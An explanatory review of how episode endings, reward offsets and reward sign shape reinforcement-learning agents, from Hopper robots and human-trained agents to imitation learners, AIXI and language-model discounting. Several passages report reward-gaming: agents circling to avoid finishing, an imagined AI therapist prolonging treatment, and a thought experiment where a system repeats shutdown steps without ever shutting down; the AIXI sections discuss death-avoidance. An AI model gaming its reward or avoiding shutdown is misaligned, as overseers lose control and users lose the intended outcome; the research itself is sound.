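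An agent that resets this often has failed to learn the task, but the count alone doesn't show that resetting was worthwhile. Exploration contributed to the problem. With SAC's usual amount of randomness, the agents still reset very frequently at the end of training, so Wan and colleagues also tried settings with less randomness.

### Whether the agent or the reward is at fault

The researchers disagree about what has gone wrong when a robot keeps falling. Farrahi and Mahmood blame a faulty reward function. Wan and colleagues argue that falling can be reasonable, since a robot that risks falling and restarting can sometimes collect more reward than one that puts avoiding falls above everything else. Zhang and Ross say that resetting the robot and penalizing the fall leaves the task's underlying goal unchanged.

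Zhang and Ross's claim holds only if the charge is high enough. At a charge of 0 or 10, the reckless robot in the first table has the higher average reward, so an agent that learns to dive is maximizing its learning objective. Nobody has proved that diving is the best policy for the real Hopper, but it earned more per step than the policies the episodic learner found.

Calling the reward function "faulty" is a little harsh, because it worked reasonably well while a fall ended the run. Its designers never had to add a penalty for falling because ending the run already acted as one. Farrahi and Mahmood's other results support this reading. Their continuing learner also matched the episodic one on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a different collection of simulated robots, and they didn't have to change any rewards there. Voelcker and colleagues note that runs in that suite don't end at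 a fall, so its reward designers could not rely on an ending to discourage falling.

Resets are also unrealistically easy in the simulator, because the robot is back on its feet at once. With the made-up speeds from the first table and the survival bonus restored, the diver earns 659 in each 150-step cycle, or 4.39 per step, against 4 for steady hopping. If each reset added 15 steps without reward (about an eighth of a second), the diver's average would fall to 3.99, and hopping would be better even without a penalty. Picking up a real robot takes much longer and may involve repairs. A designer who wants a machine that works in a real building therefore has good reason to object to the diving, even though it earns more reward in the simulator.

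Farrahi and Mahmood found a similar problem in Reacher, a task with no falls, in which a robot arm moves its fingertip to a target. The original reward is higher the closer the fingertip is to the target, and a timer moves the target every 50 steps. In their continuing version, the target moved only after the arm reached it. Under the original reward, reaching it would have brought a more distant target and a lower reward, so the best policy would have been to hover beside the first target and never touch it. They therefore replaced the original reward with 100 for each successful reach.

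## Human trainers who give mostly positive reward

If an agent would earn mostly positive reward by continuing, ending the run when it reaches its goal penalizes it for getting there, just as ending a run penalizes a robot for falling. The agent then has a reason not to finish. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) studied this problem in agents that got all their reward from a person watching them. The tasks in the study were tiny, and researchers today more often ask people to compare pieces of behavior than to reward an agent as it moves.

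Each trainer pressed one key for +1 and another for −1. From these presses, the program learned to predict how much reward the trainer would give for each action in each state, and the agent used the predictions as its reward function. The trainer decided the task objective, but the agent's designer chose how to discount reward and how to treat endings. Knox and Stone wanted to know which choices led to the behavior the trainer intended.

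### Positive circuits

Knox and Stone first checked two older sets of training sessions, in which 27 people had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 had taught a simulated car to climb a hill. In 45 of the 46 sessions, the positive rewards added up to more than the negative ones, and in the other session they were equal. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game, but their trainers still gave more positive reward than negative.

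Suppose a trainer gives 1 for each step towards a goal and 0 for each step away, and reaching the goal ends the run. An agent one step from the goal can finish and collect 1. It can also step back, step forward again and keep pacing, which is worth

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1−γ²).

Pacing has a higher discounted return than finishing when γ is above about 0.62, and at γ = 0.99 its return is about 50. To make finishing the better choice, the trainer would have to give a reward of about 50 for reaching the goal or subtract at least 0.97 for each step back.

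Knox and Stone call a loop with a positive total reward a positive circuit. In their example, a loop that averages 0.5 reward per step is worth 0.5/(1−0.99) = 50 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the loop's value is infinite, so no finite reward at the goal can exceed it.

This may be why earlier researchers had settled on low discount factors for human reward, a pattern nobody had pointed out before. Most used values between 0 and 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away had a weight of 0.13.

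### Nineteen models of what trainers reward

The first test used the 19 trainers from the car task, in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Knox and Stone fitted a reward model to each trainer's key presses and trained new agents on it at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent had 4,000 runs of at most 400 steps.

At γ = 1, all 19 reward models led to the worst possible performance: the car never reached the top in the last 500 runs. The same happened with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. With every model, the agents collected more predicted reward per run at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so they were not simply failing to learn. Knox and Stone watched the agents for five of the models at γ = 1, and all five were going round in circles. Many agents climbed the hill well early in training but later stopped.

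The original trainers, however, had taught agents with γ = 0, which respond only to the immediate reward. Someone teaching a more farsighted agent might have noticed the circling and pressed the keys differently.

### Live trainers at five discount factors

In Knox and Stone's next experiment, people trained the agent while it used the discount factor being tested. The trainers, recruited online, had to teach a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible in a grid of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 steps. A session ended after the robot reached the water five times or took 300 steps. The program recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step, so the robot nearly always did what was best according to the current reward model.

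After Knox and Stone discarded unusable sessions, they had 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 trainers at discount factors (γ) of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Success fell as γ rose. Compared with γ = 0, significantly fewer robots reached the water all five times at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) and at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), but the difference at γ = 0.7 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

The trainers did adapt to the discount factor. At γ = 0 all of them gave mostly positive reward, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave mostly negative reward. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot responded only to the punishment key. But the trainers seldom adapted enough to eliminate positive circuits. When training stopped, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one, including half of those from trainers who had given mostly negative reward. At every discount factor, the robots that never reached the water had the trainers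 with the highest ratios of praise to punishment.

A designer could remove positive circuits by making every reward negative. Knox and Stone reject this because it makes any ending attractive, including a failure, as in the example of the goal and the pit. It would also prevent the trainer from deciding which endings are good.

### The same grid with no ending

They instead tried changing the ending so that reaching the water took the robot back to the start, and the rewards afterwards still counted. In the pacing example, this makes the goal attractive again, because an agent that keeps walking to the goal earns 1 on every step, while one that paces earns 1 on every second step.

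This time there were 20, 21, 20, 23 and 23 trainers at the same five discount factors. The success rate was highest at γ = 0.99, where 19 of the 23 robots reached the water five times within the limit. At γ = 0.9, 14 of 20 did. The rate was lowest at γ = 1, with 12 of 23, although even the gap between 0.99 and 1 was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Knox and Stone describe the result at 0.99 as the first time anyone had successfully taught such a farsighted agent with live human reward.

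With γ = 0, an agent can learn from a reward model what to do in each square, but not where it is supposed to end up. To test whether a higher γ helped with this, Knox and Stone took the successful robots and started them from ten squares off the shortest route. Of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten. When the shortest route was blocked, nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. Differences in how the robots explored the grid during training may explain part of the difference, but the results are still a good argument against simply setting γ to 0.

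### When the agent can't update every state

A program can't keep recalculating the value of every state in a large task. Knox and Stone therefore built a second agent that planned ahead from its current square, so it updated nearby squares much more often than distant ones. Many common learning algorithms have the same bias toward nearby states.

At γ = 0.99 in the task without an ending, this agent took 272 steps on average to first reach the water, compared with 93 for the agent that updated every square, and significantly fewer of its trainers got it to the water ten times (p = 0.0001). All the value estimates start at 0, so positive reward makes squares near the robot look better than squares it hasn't visited. The robot then stays near the squares it has already visited, and its trainer never gets to reward the squares near the water. An offset slowed Q-learning in the queue for a similar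 reason.

With local bias, removing the ending did not clearly improve overall success, but it may have made good behavior more stable. After finding the shortest route, 4 of 11 robots in the continuing version went back to worse behavior, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version (p = 0.09).

The last experiment added a black pit that was closer to the start than the water was. The four groups had only 14 to 16 trainers each. The agent that updated every square was again far easier to teach in the continuing version (p < 0.0001 for reaching the water ten times). For the agent with local bias, the two versions did not differ significantly.

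In the episodic version, the locally biased agent did better than the one that updated every square (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that it was worse at finding positive circuits. If so, better planning would have made the agent less useful, because it would have pursued a bad learning objective more effectively.

They advised using a low γ or treating the task as continuing whenever a trainer might want to teach an agent to reach a goal. For practical systems of the time, they preferred the low γ because they had no solution to local bias.

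### Comparisons leave the constant open

A trainer with two keys at least decides whether a reward is positive or negative. A person who only compares two clips doesn't. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward function by assuming that a person prefers the first clip with probability

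exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards in the two clips. Suppose the totals are 3 and 1, which gives a probability of 0.88. If each clip has 25 steps and the designer adds 1 to every reward, the totals become 28 and 26, and the probability is still 0.88. So comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the constant, however many the researchers collect.

Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by shifting the learned rewards to have a mean of 0. This shift, like reward centering, would have been risky if runs could end early, but they had removed all endings that depended on what the agent did. In the robot tasks, they replaced the ending after a fall with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they still reset the game when it was over but hid the resets from the agent, so it experienced one continuous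 run.

Their stated reason was that an ending reveals information about the task even when the rewards are hidden, and they wanted the agent to learn only from people. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same problem, which arises because longer runs are usually better in these robot tasks. Its experiments also removed the endings, but replaced them with a survival bonus.

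### Feedback about actions

The formula assumes that people add up the reward in each clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, by Knox, Stone and five others, explores what happens if people instead judge how good the decisions were. In a grid where every step gives a reward of −1, one clip might show the agent taking two steps towards the goal, and another might show it taking two steps away. Both clips total −2, but most people would prefer the first.

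The optimal advantage of an action measures this kind of quality. It is the value of taking the action and acting as well as possible afterwards, minus the value of acting as well as possible from the start. The best action in a state therefore has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages. In the grid, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, because the agent wastes that step and needs another to get back. The trainer's rewards in the pacing example, 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, equal half the advantage plus an offset of 1.

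If people judge clips by advantage, the usual method learns the advantage and then treats it as a reward. This works surprisingly well when the learned function is exact, because no loop has a positive total reward and the action with the highest immediate reward is always optimal, whatever the discount factor. But the comparisons don't determine what constant is added to the learned function. In the grid, pacing still loses 0.5 per step on average with an offset of 0.5; with an offset of 1.5 it gains 0.5 per step, and an undiscounted agent will never finish.

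The paper tests this in 90 small grids with simulated preferences. Across 1,080 runs, it compares agents that used the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action the function scored highest. An offset can't affect the second kind of agent, because it raises the scores of all actions equally. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the total reward of the most rewarding loop correctly predicted which agent did better. When that total was positive, the agent using the function as a reward avoided ending the run, which hurt its performance if the task called for finishing and helped otherwise. A negative total had the opposite effect.

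Training with extra steps of reward 0 after the ending, the remedy described earlier, moved the highest score in each state toward 0 but not all the way. The paper also suggests that this problem may partly explain why researchers so often make all runs the same length.

Even with the right offset, feedback about actions can go out of date. In his lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox considers a reward of 0 for each step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. An agent that maximizes total reward will reach the goal. If someone moves the goal, this reward still favors steps towards the old location, whereas a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal would still describe the task.

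### Paying the agent for being close

A person may also prefer a clip because it ends in a promising state. Christiano and colleagues saw signs of this in their robot tasks, where agents trained on 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better than agents given the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward function made the task easier to learn by giving positive reward to behavior that usually comes before high reward.

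*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can go wrong, using an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an instrumental goal, a state that is useful only because of where it leads. The reward there is −1, and the agent can stay or move on. If it moves on, it reaches the terminal goal, which is what the person wants, and receives a large reward M before returning to the common state.

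The person wants a high average reward. The table uses ε = 0.01 and M = 100. Under the best policy, the agent always keeps moving and averages a reward of 0.97 per step. The values are differential values under that policy, shifted so that the common state has value 0. The last column is a reward function that mixes 97% true reward with 3% value.

| State | True reward | Share of time, best policy | Value | Mixed reward |
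|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 1% | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 1% | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The instrumental goal has nearly the same value as the terminal goal because it is only one step away. Mixing in a small share of that value raises the instrumental goal's reward from −1 to 1.9. An agent that stays there forever averages 1.9 per step under the mixed reward, while one that keeps moving averages 1.0. So the agent stays, and its average true reward is −1, the lowest possible. With these numbers, staying becomes the best choice under the mixed reward once value makes up just over 2% of the mixture.

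A never-ending task and an average-reward objective fixed the problem of an offset, but they don't help here because the difference in reward between states has changed. Rewarding the agent with the exact advantage function would have avoided the problem, because advantage compares actions within the same state. Staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of about −2, so the agent would move on.

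Marklund and colleagues also prove that the standard method can produce such a reward function. They assume people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it ends. With unlimited data, the method learns the value function itself, up to a constant, if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state and the comparisons link all the states. In the three-state example, that leads to the worst policy for any M above about 1. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value, which can be just as harmful if M is large and ε is small.

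The result depends on the agent being unable to return often to the state that people want, but able to stay in, or keep returning to, a state that is merely promising. Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent must use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with compulsive habits. If its reward came from comparisons between transcripts, it might keep asking a patient to resist a habit for one minute, collecting reward each time, and never build up to a cure that would end the treatment.

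In the last example from Marklund and colleagues, a thought experiment, a person wants an AI system to shut itself down, and the learned reward also gives credit for steps toward shutdown. The system could then earn more reward by repeating those steps than by completing the shutdown. The theorem about slight mixtures covers only the three-state task. Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to mix reward and value less neatly than their definition requires, and they leave open how often the problem arises in practice.

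## When every reward has the same sign: imitation learners and an idealised agent that can die

Knox and Stone's trainers could press the punishment key, but in adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent to behave like an expert, a formula can fix the sign of every reward before training begins. The designer supplies recordings of the expert instead of a reward function. A classifier learns to tell the expert's behavior from the agent's. Its output D, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that a given action in a given state came from the expert. The agent receives a higher reward for actions with a higher D, and the agent and the classifier train in alternation.

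Designers have mostly used three formulas to turn D into a reward. The logarithms here are natural ones.

| D | −log(1−D) | log D | log D − log(1−D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three rewards rise with D. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) explain in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that if every run has the same length, maximizing any of them reduces some measure of the difference between the agent's behavior and the expert's. But if runs can end and the ending counts as 0, then −log(1−D), which is never negative, gives the agent a reason to avoid every ending, and log D, which is never positive, gives it a reason to reach one quickly. With D at 0.5 throughout and γ = 0.99, carrying on forever is worth 69 under −log(1−D) and −69 under log D.

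### A detour that outscores the expert

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with three states. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal, which ends the run. If the agent goes back to the first state once before finishing, the move from the first state to the second makes up half of its actions and half of the expert's, so an ideal classifier gives that move D = 1/2. The move to the goal makes up a quarter of the agent's actions and half of the expert's, so its D is 2/3. The expert never moves back, so D is 0 for that action.

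Under −log(1−D), these three steps earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the detour has a higher return than the expert's route (2.44 versus 1.78) because the agent collects the reward for the opening step twice.

Retraining the classifier hardly helps. As the agent adds loops, finishing makes up a smaller share of its behavior and the reward for finishing rises, but only to log(n + 2) at n loops per run. Finishing beats one more loop when that reward exceeds 34.5, which would take about 10¹⁵ loops per run.

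Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider a simpler classifier that gives the same positive reward for every expert action and 0 for anything else. The agent then benefits from looping for the same reason as in the pacing example.

The bias of −log(1−D) helps when the goal of the task is to stay alive. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper with a classifier fixed at 0.5, so the robot received a reward of 0.69 per step whatever it did and learned nothing from the expert. It still scored around 1,000 on the task's original reward, about a third of the expert's score, and outperformed behavioral cloning, which trains an agent directly on the expert's actions. A Hopper that stands still also scores about 1,000, so the agent may have learned little more than how to avoid falling.

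The same formula failed completely with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to touch one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block against another. The agent had 600 demonstrations from people steering the arm in virtual reality. Finishing the task would have ended the agent's positive reward.

### Learning what an ending is worth

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by adding an explicit state after the end of each run and having the classifier score it like any other. If the agent falls sooner than the expert, the added state makes up a larger share of the agent's data than of the expert's, so D for that state drops and falling becomes less attractive. If the agent lingers where the expert finishes, D for the added state rises.

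In the three-state example, suppose D is 1/2 after the end. An agent that finishes receives 0.69 at every later step, while one that loops receives it only at every second step, so finishing is better. Any constant part of the reward now continues after the end, so it no longer favors long or short runs. With this repair, the agent quickly learned both arm tasks.

Orsini and colleagues tested the repair on a much larger scale, in a study that trained more than 500,000 agents on ten robot tasks. In five of these tasks, a run ended early if the robot fell or dropped an object, so longer runs generally meant better behavior. Without the after-end state, −log(1−D) did much better than the other formulas on those five tasks, but this advantage disappeared when the state was added. Orsini and colleagues conclude that the reward's bias, more than imitation of the expert, drove much of the learning.

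If all endings lead to the same after-end state, the agent gets the same reward there whether the ending was good or bad. In one of Jena and colleagues' grid tasks, opening any of four doors ends the run, but only the red door counts as success. If the expert always opens the red door, the classifier may learn a high reward for the after-end state, and the agent can then get that reward by opening any door.

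Jena and colleagues instead propose log D − log(1−D), which an earlier imitation method also used. They call this reward neutral because it can take either sign. If an expert action earns R and any other action earns −R, a loop that alternates between the two gains nothing overall, and ending the episode early with a non-expert action loses R. The table shows how often the trained agents completed each task.

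| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Red door of four | Red door, then blue | Avoiding lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward after the end | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

In the third row, the agents had no expert to learn from, only a constant penalty of 0.69 per step. They still solved the empty room every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode. Each figure comes from 60 test runs, so the gap between 93% and 97% is two or three runs. The fourth row shows results for Jena and colleagues' version of the repair, with a different learning algorithm from the one Kostrikov and colleagues used.

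The neutral reward has its own bias early in training. An untrained agent behaves nothing like the expert, so D is low and nearly every reward is negative. Kostrikov and colleagues had already warned that agents trained with this formula often learn to end the run early.

The results in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) fit this warning. The scores below are normalized, and successful imitation scores near 1.

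| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Neutral | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| Exponential, e^D | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

The choice of formula made almost no difference in HalfCheetah and Reacher, which have no early endings. In the other four tasks the robot can end the run by falling, and of the formulas in the table only −log(1−D) worked in all four. Wang and Li also tried D, its square and its square root, which are never negative either, and all three did about as well as −log(1−D). They suggest that the bias toward survival may be less widespread than people thought. But ending early isn't a sensible aim in any of the six tasks, so these tasks couldn't have exposed that bias.

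The last row shows that a positive sign isn't enough. The exponential reward is always between 1 and 2.7, so even an action that looks nothing like the expert's earns at least 1, which Wang and Li suspect harms early learning. The learning algorithm also matters, since the neutral reward did poorly on BipedalWalker with PPO but very well with TD3.

### What later work uses

Bias of this kind can make one algorithm look better than another when neither has learned much from the expert. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tests for it. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the run. Every step earns +1 in the first test, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in the second, so it should stop. Of three implementations of the same imitation algorithm, two matched the expert in the first test but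 did worse than random in the second. The third succeeded only in the second test.

The developers of imitation, a software library for this kind of research, avoid the problem by making all runs the same length. By default, the library won't train adversarial imitation learners on tasks whose runs can vary in length. The developers point out in its documentation that an agent can solve some common test tasks by learning only the sign of the reward. They think Kostrikov and colleagues' repair leaves this hint in place and only lets every algorithm exploit it equally well.

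In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) ran their robot tasks for exactly 1,000 steps but let miniature Atari games end normally, because fixed lengths made performance in the games much worse. In those games, log D and the neutral reward did badly, probably because their mostly negative rewards encouraged agents to end the game. They also had a language model propose new reward formulas and tested 200 of them on a version of Space Invaders. The winning formula always gives a reward between 0 and 1. It also outperformed −log(1−D) in the games, so the sign of its reward can't fully explain its success.

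Explicit after-end states are also still in use. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, fine-tuned a large pretrained robot model with a reward learned from demonstrations. This reward is positive for the expert's actions and negative for wrong ones in familiar states, and 0 in unfamiliar states. When the simulator signals success, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave.

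### An agent whose predictions can run out

An ending can also be worth 0 for a mathematical agent. Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a model of a general-purpose agent. AIXI considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. It initially gives shorter programs more weight, updates the weights with evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because its predictions are uncomputable.

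Some of those programs stop producing output, either because they halt or because they get stuck in an endless calculation. No algorithm can identify all of them, so AIXI has to include them. As a result, the probabilities it gives to the possible next observations may add up to less than 1, such as 0.98.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 0.02 as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it dies at that step. The agent chooses each action in response to the latest observation, so it can't act again without another observation.

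They prove that this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Any world with missing probability can be converted into a second world where that probability leads to a permanent death state with reward 0. A policy's expected score in the second world includes every term from the first, plus a term for each step the agent might spend dead. Each added term is a probability times a discount weight times 0, so every policy has the same expected score in both worlds. The agent therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, even though nobody specified one.

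Two short proofs follow for an informed agent, which already knows the true probabilities. Suppose one of its actions leads to certain, immediate death. That action has a value of 0. Martin and colleagues assume that at least one other action has a nonzero value.

- If no reward can be negative, the other action's value must be positive. The agent therefore never takes the fatal action.
- If every reward is negative, any action that leaves some chance of survival has a negative value. The agent therefore takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

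Changing the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] makes death the best possible outcome instead of the worst. An offset would change nothing if the probabilities always added up to 1, but here it doesn't apply to the reward of 0 that the agent implicitly receives after death.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example of the effect that is easy to calculate. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but half the time the agent dies before receiving it. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3. The other rows come from adding a constant to both rewards.

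| Added to each reward | Always safe | Always risky, death stays at 0 | Always risky, death shifts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.33 | −2.33 |

If the reward after death stays at 0, the agent switches to the risky action once the designer subtracts more than 0.5 from the other rewards. In the middle row both rewards are still positive, at 0.4 and 1.4, but the agent accepts a 50% chance of dying at every step. The theorem about non-negative rewards rules out only certain death. If the reward after death shifts along with the others, the safe action is better in every row.

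### Growing surer of survival

AIXI, unlike the informed agent, has to learn how dangerous its world is. Suppose each step carries a 10% risk of death, and AIXI starts by giving equal weight to the true hypothesis and to one that predicts the same observations without the risk. The probability of surviving a step is 1 under the safe hypothesis and 0.9 under the true one, so each step survived multiplies the true hypothesis's relative weight by 0.9. After 22 steps, the true hypothesis has 9% of the total weight, and AIXI's estimate of the risk has fallen from 5% to 0.9%.

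This is sound Bayesian reasoning, since survival is evidence of safety. But only about one agent in ten would survive 22 steps, and the others would die without correcting their estimates. Martin and colleagues prove that the relative weight of the risky hypothesis can never rise along the agent's own history. They also prove that AIXI's estimated chance of death, for the actions it takes, approaches zero even if the true risk doesn't.

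AIXI may still expect other actions to kill it. In Martin and colleagues' example, the agent stands near a cliff, where one action is perfectly safe and the other is a fatal jump. With non-negative rewards, an agent that expects the jump to be fatal never jumps. The safe action gives the same observations whether or not the jump is fatal, so the agent's experience doesn't change its belief about the jump. It becomes sure that it will live forever, while still believing that jumping would kill it.

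### Death or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program that stops producing output may just have no further predictions. AIXI could also expect endless blank observations after its hardware is destroyed, in which case no probability would be missing. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, an updated version of the paper, Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified the death interpretation.

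Their alternative treats the missing probability as ignorance. The agent considers every way of spreading it over possible futures and judges each policy by the worst case. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future gives 0 forever, and the policy's value is the same as under the death interpretation. With negative rewards the two interpretations give different values, because the worst future gives the lowest reward forever rather than 0. Missing probability is then as bad as the worst possible outcome, so the agent can't gain by seeking it. Adding a constant to every reward also moves the worst case, as in the last column of the table, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

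The theorem about seeking death therefore depends on the death interpretation, while the theorem about avoiding death holds under both interpretations as long as 0 is the lowest possible reward. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that judging by the worst case is justified either, and they suggest there may be a better way to redistribute the missing probability.

### From AIXI to agents that people can build

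Martin and colleagues caution that computable agents may behave differently from AIXI. The arithmetic behind their two proofs still applies, because it requires only that the agent maximizes its score and that an ending is worth 0. The imitation learners are far simpler than AIXI, and many of them avoided or sought endings according to the sign of their rewards. But a designer can change what an ending is worth, as Kostrikov and colleagues did, and then the sign of the other rewards alone doesn't determine whether the agent avoids or seeks it.

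The result about growing confidence is harder to transfer. A Hopper in training falls many times, and the learning algorithm records every fall, so its estimate of the danger can go up as well as down. AIXI has only one life and no data from other agents' lives. The closest real case would be a system that keeps learning during one long deployment, with no data from copies that were destroyed or switched off.

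Martin and colleagues also tentatively propose negative rewards as a safety measure. Once the agent became capable enough, it would have a reason to destroy itself instead of continuing to improve itself, so nobody would have to define or enforce a limit on its abilities. They concede that such an agent would be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. The proposal also requires the agent to assign its own destruction a value of 0. If it expected negative rewards to continue afterwards, it might have no reason to destroy itself.

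## Language models: discounting, reward baselines and response length

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After training a model to predict existing text, developers often use reinforcement learning to make its answers more accurate or more useful. In this stage, the model's output determines how long each run lasts, because one of the possible tokens marks the end of the response.

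*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model training in the usual terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. A run ends when the model produces the end token or reaches a maximum length. Usually every reward before the last is 0, and the last depends on the whole response, such as 1 for a correct answer to a math problem and 0 for a wrong one. Nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1. They don't need discounting to keep the total reward finite, because the maximum length already does that.

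*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts a single response at about 500 tokens for an easy math problem and 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem. An agent built on a language model works in turns. The model writes a response, a tool such as a search engine returns a result, and the model writes again. One job can take from 10 to more than 100 turns and from 100,000 to a million tokens, and there is usually still only one reward, at the end.

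The designer of such an agent has to decide what counts as a step. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) describes three options: a token, a whole response, or the whole job. Many developers choose the whole job so they can use algorithms made for single responses. But a run with only one step has no delay to discount, so γ is effectively 1, and the algorithm can't give individual turns their own credit.

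### The price of a later answer

If each token is a step and a response has T tokens, a final reward R is worth γᵀ⁻¹R at the first token. The table shows how quickly γᵀ⁻¹ shrinks as T grows.

| γ per token | Effective horizon | Weight after 500 tokens | After 5,000 | After 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 tokens | 0.007 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 tokens | 0.61 | 0.007 | practically 0 |
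| 0.9999 | 10,000 tokens | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that discounting is impractical for language models for this reason. The reward is typically all or nothing and comes at the end, so a discount suppresses the signal that training depends on. Raising γ gradually to 1 would also keep changing the scale of the rewards. The objection is strong against γ = 0.99, the usual value for simulated robots, but much weaker against a γ that suits the length of the responses.

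A discount also makes the model trade accuracy for brevity. Suppose it can write 1,000 tokens and be right 60% of the time, or write 3,000 and be right 80% of the time. At γ = 0.9999 the two options are worth 0.54 and 0.59, so the longer one is better. At γ = 0.9998 they are worth 0.49 and 0.44, so the shorter one is better. The two options are worth the same at an effective horizon of about 7,000 tokens.

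### Shorter reasoning at the same accuracy

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, apply Blackwell optimality to this trade. Let p be the probability of a correct answer and L the average length of the correct answers. When γ is close to 1,

discounted value ≈ p × (1 − (1−γ)(L−1)).

As γ approaches 1, differences in p outweigh differences in L. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest accuracy available, and the shortest correct answers among policies with that accuracy. The proof covers any finite set of policies, even one that leaves out the best policy overall. Discounting can rank such a set because the score averages over the starting prompts.

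Discounting and a small penalty per token, which Ayoub and colleagues describe as equivalent, both put accuracy first but treat wrong answers differently. Under discounting, a wrong answer is worth 0 at any length. A penalty per token makes a long wrong answer worse than a short one, so the model has a reason to give up early on a question it can't solve.

They trained four open models on math problems with and without a discount. They discounted only the reward for correctness, based on the number of tokens the model used for reasoning. When they counted every token in the response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the grader needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

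| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
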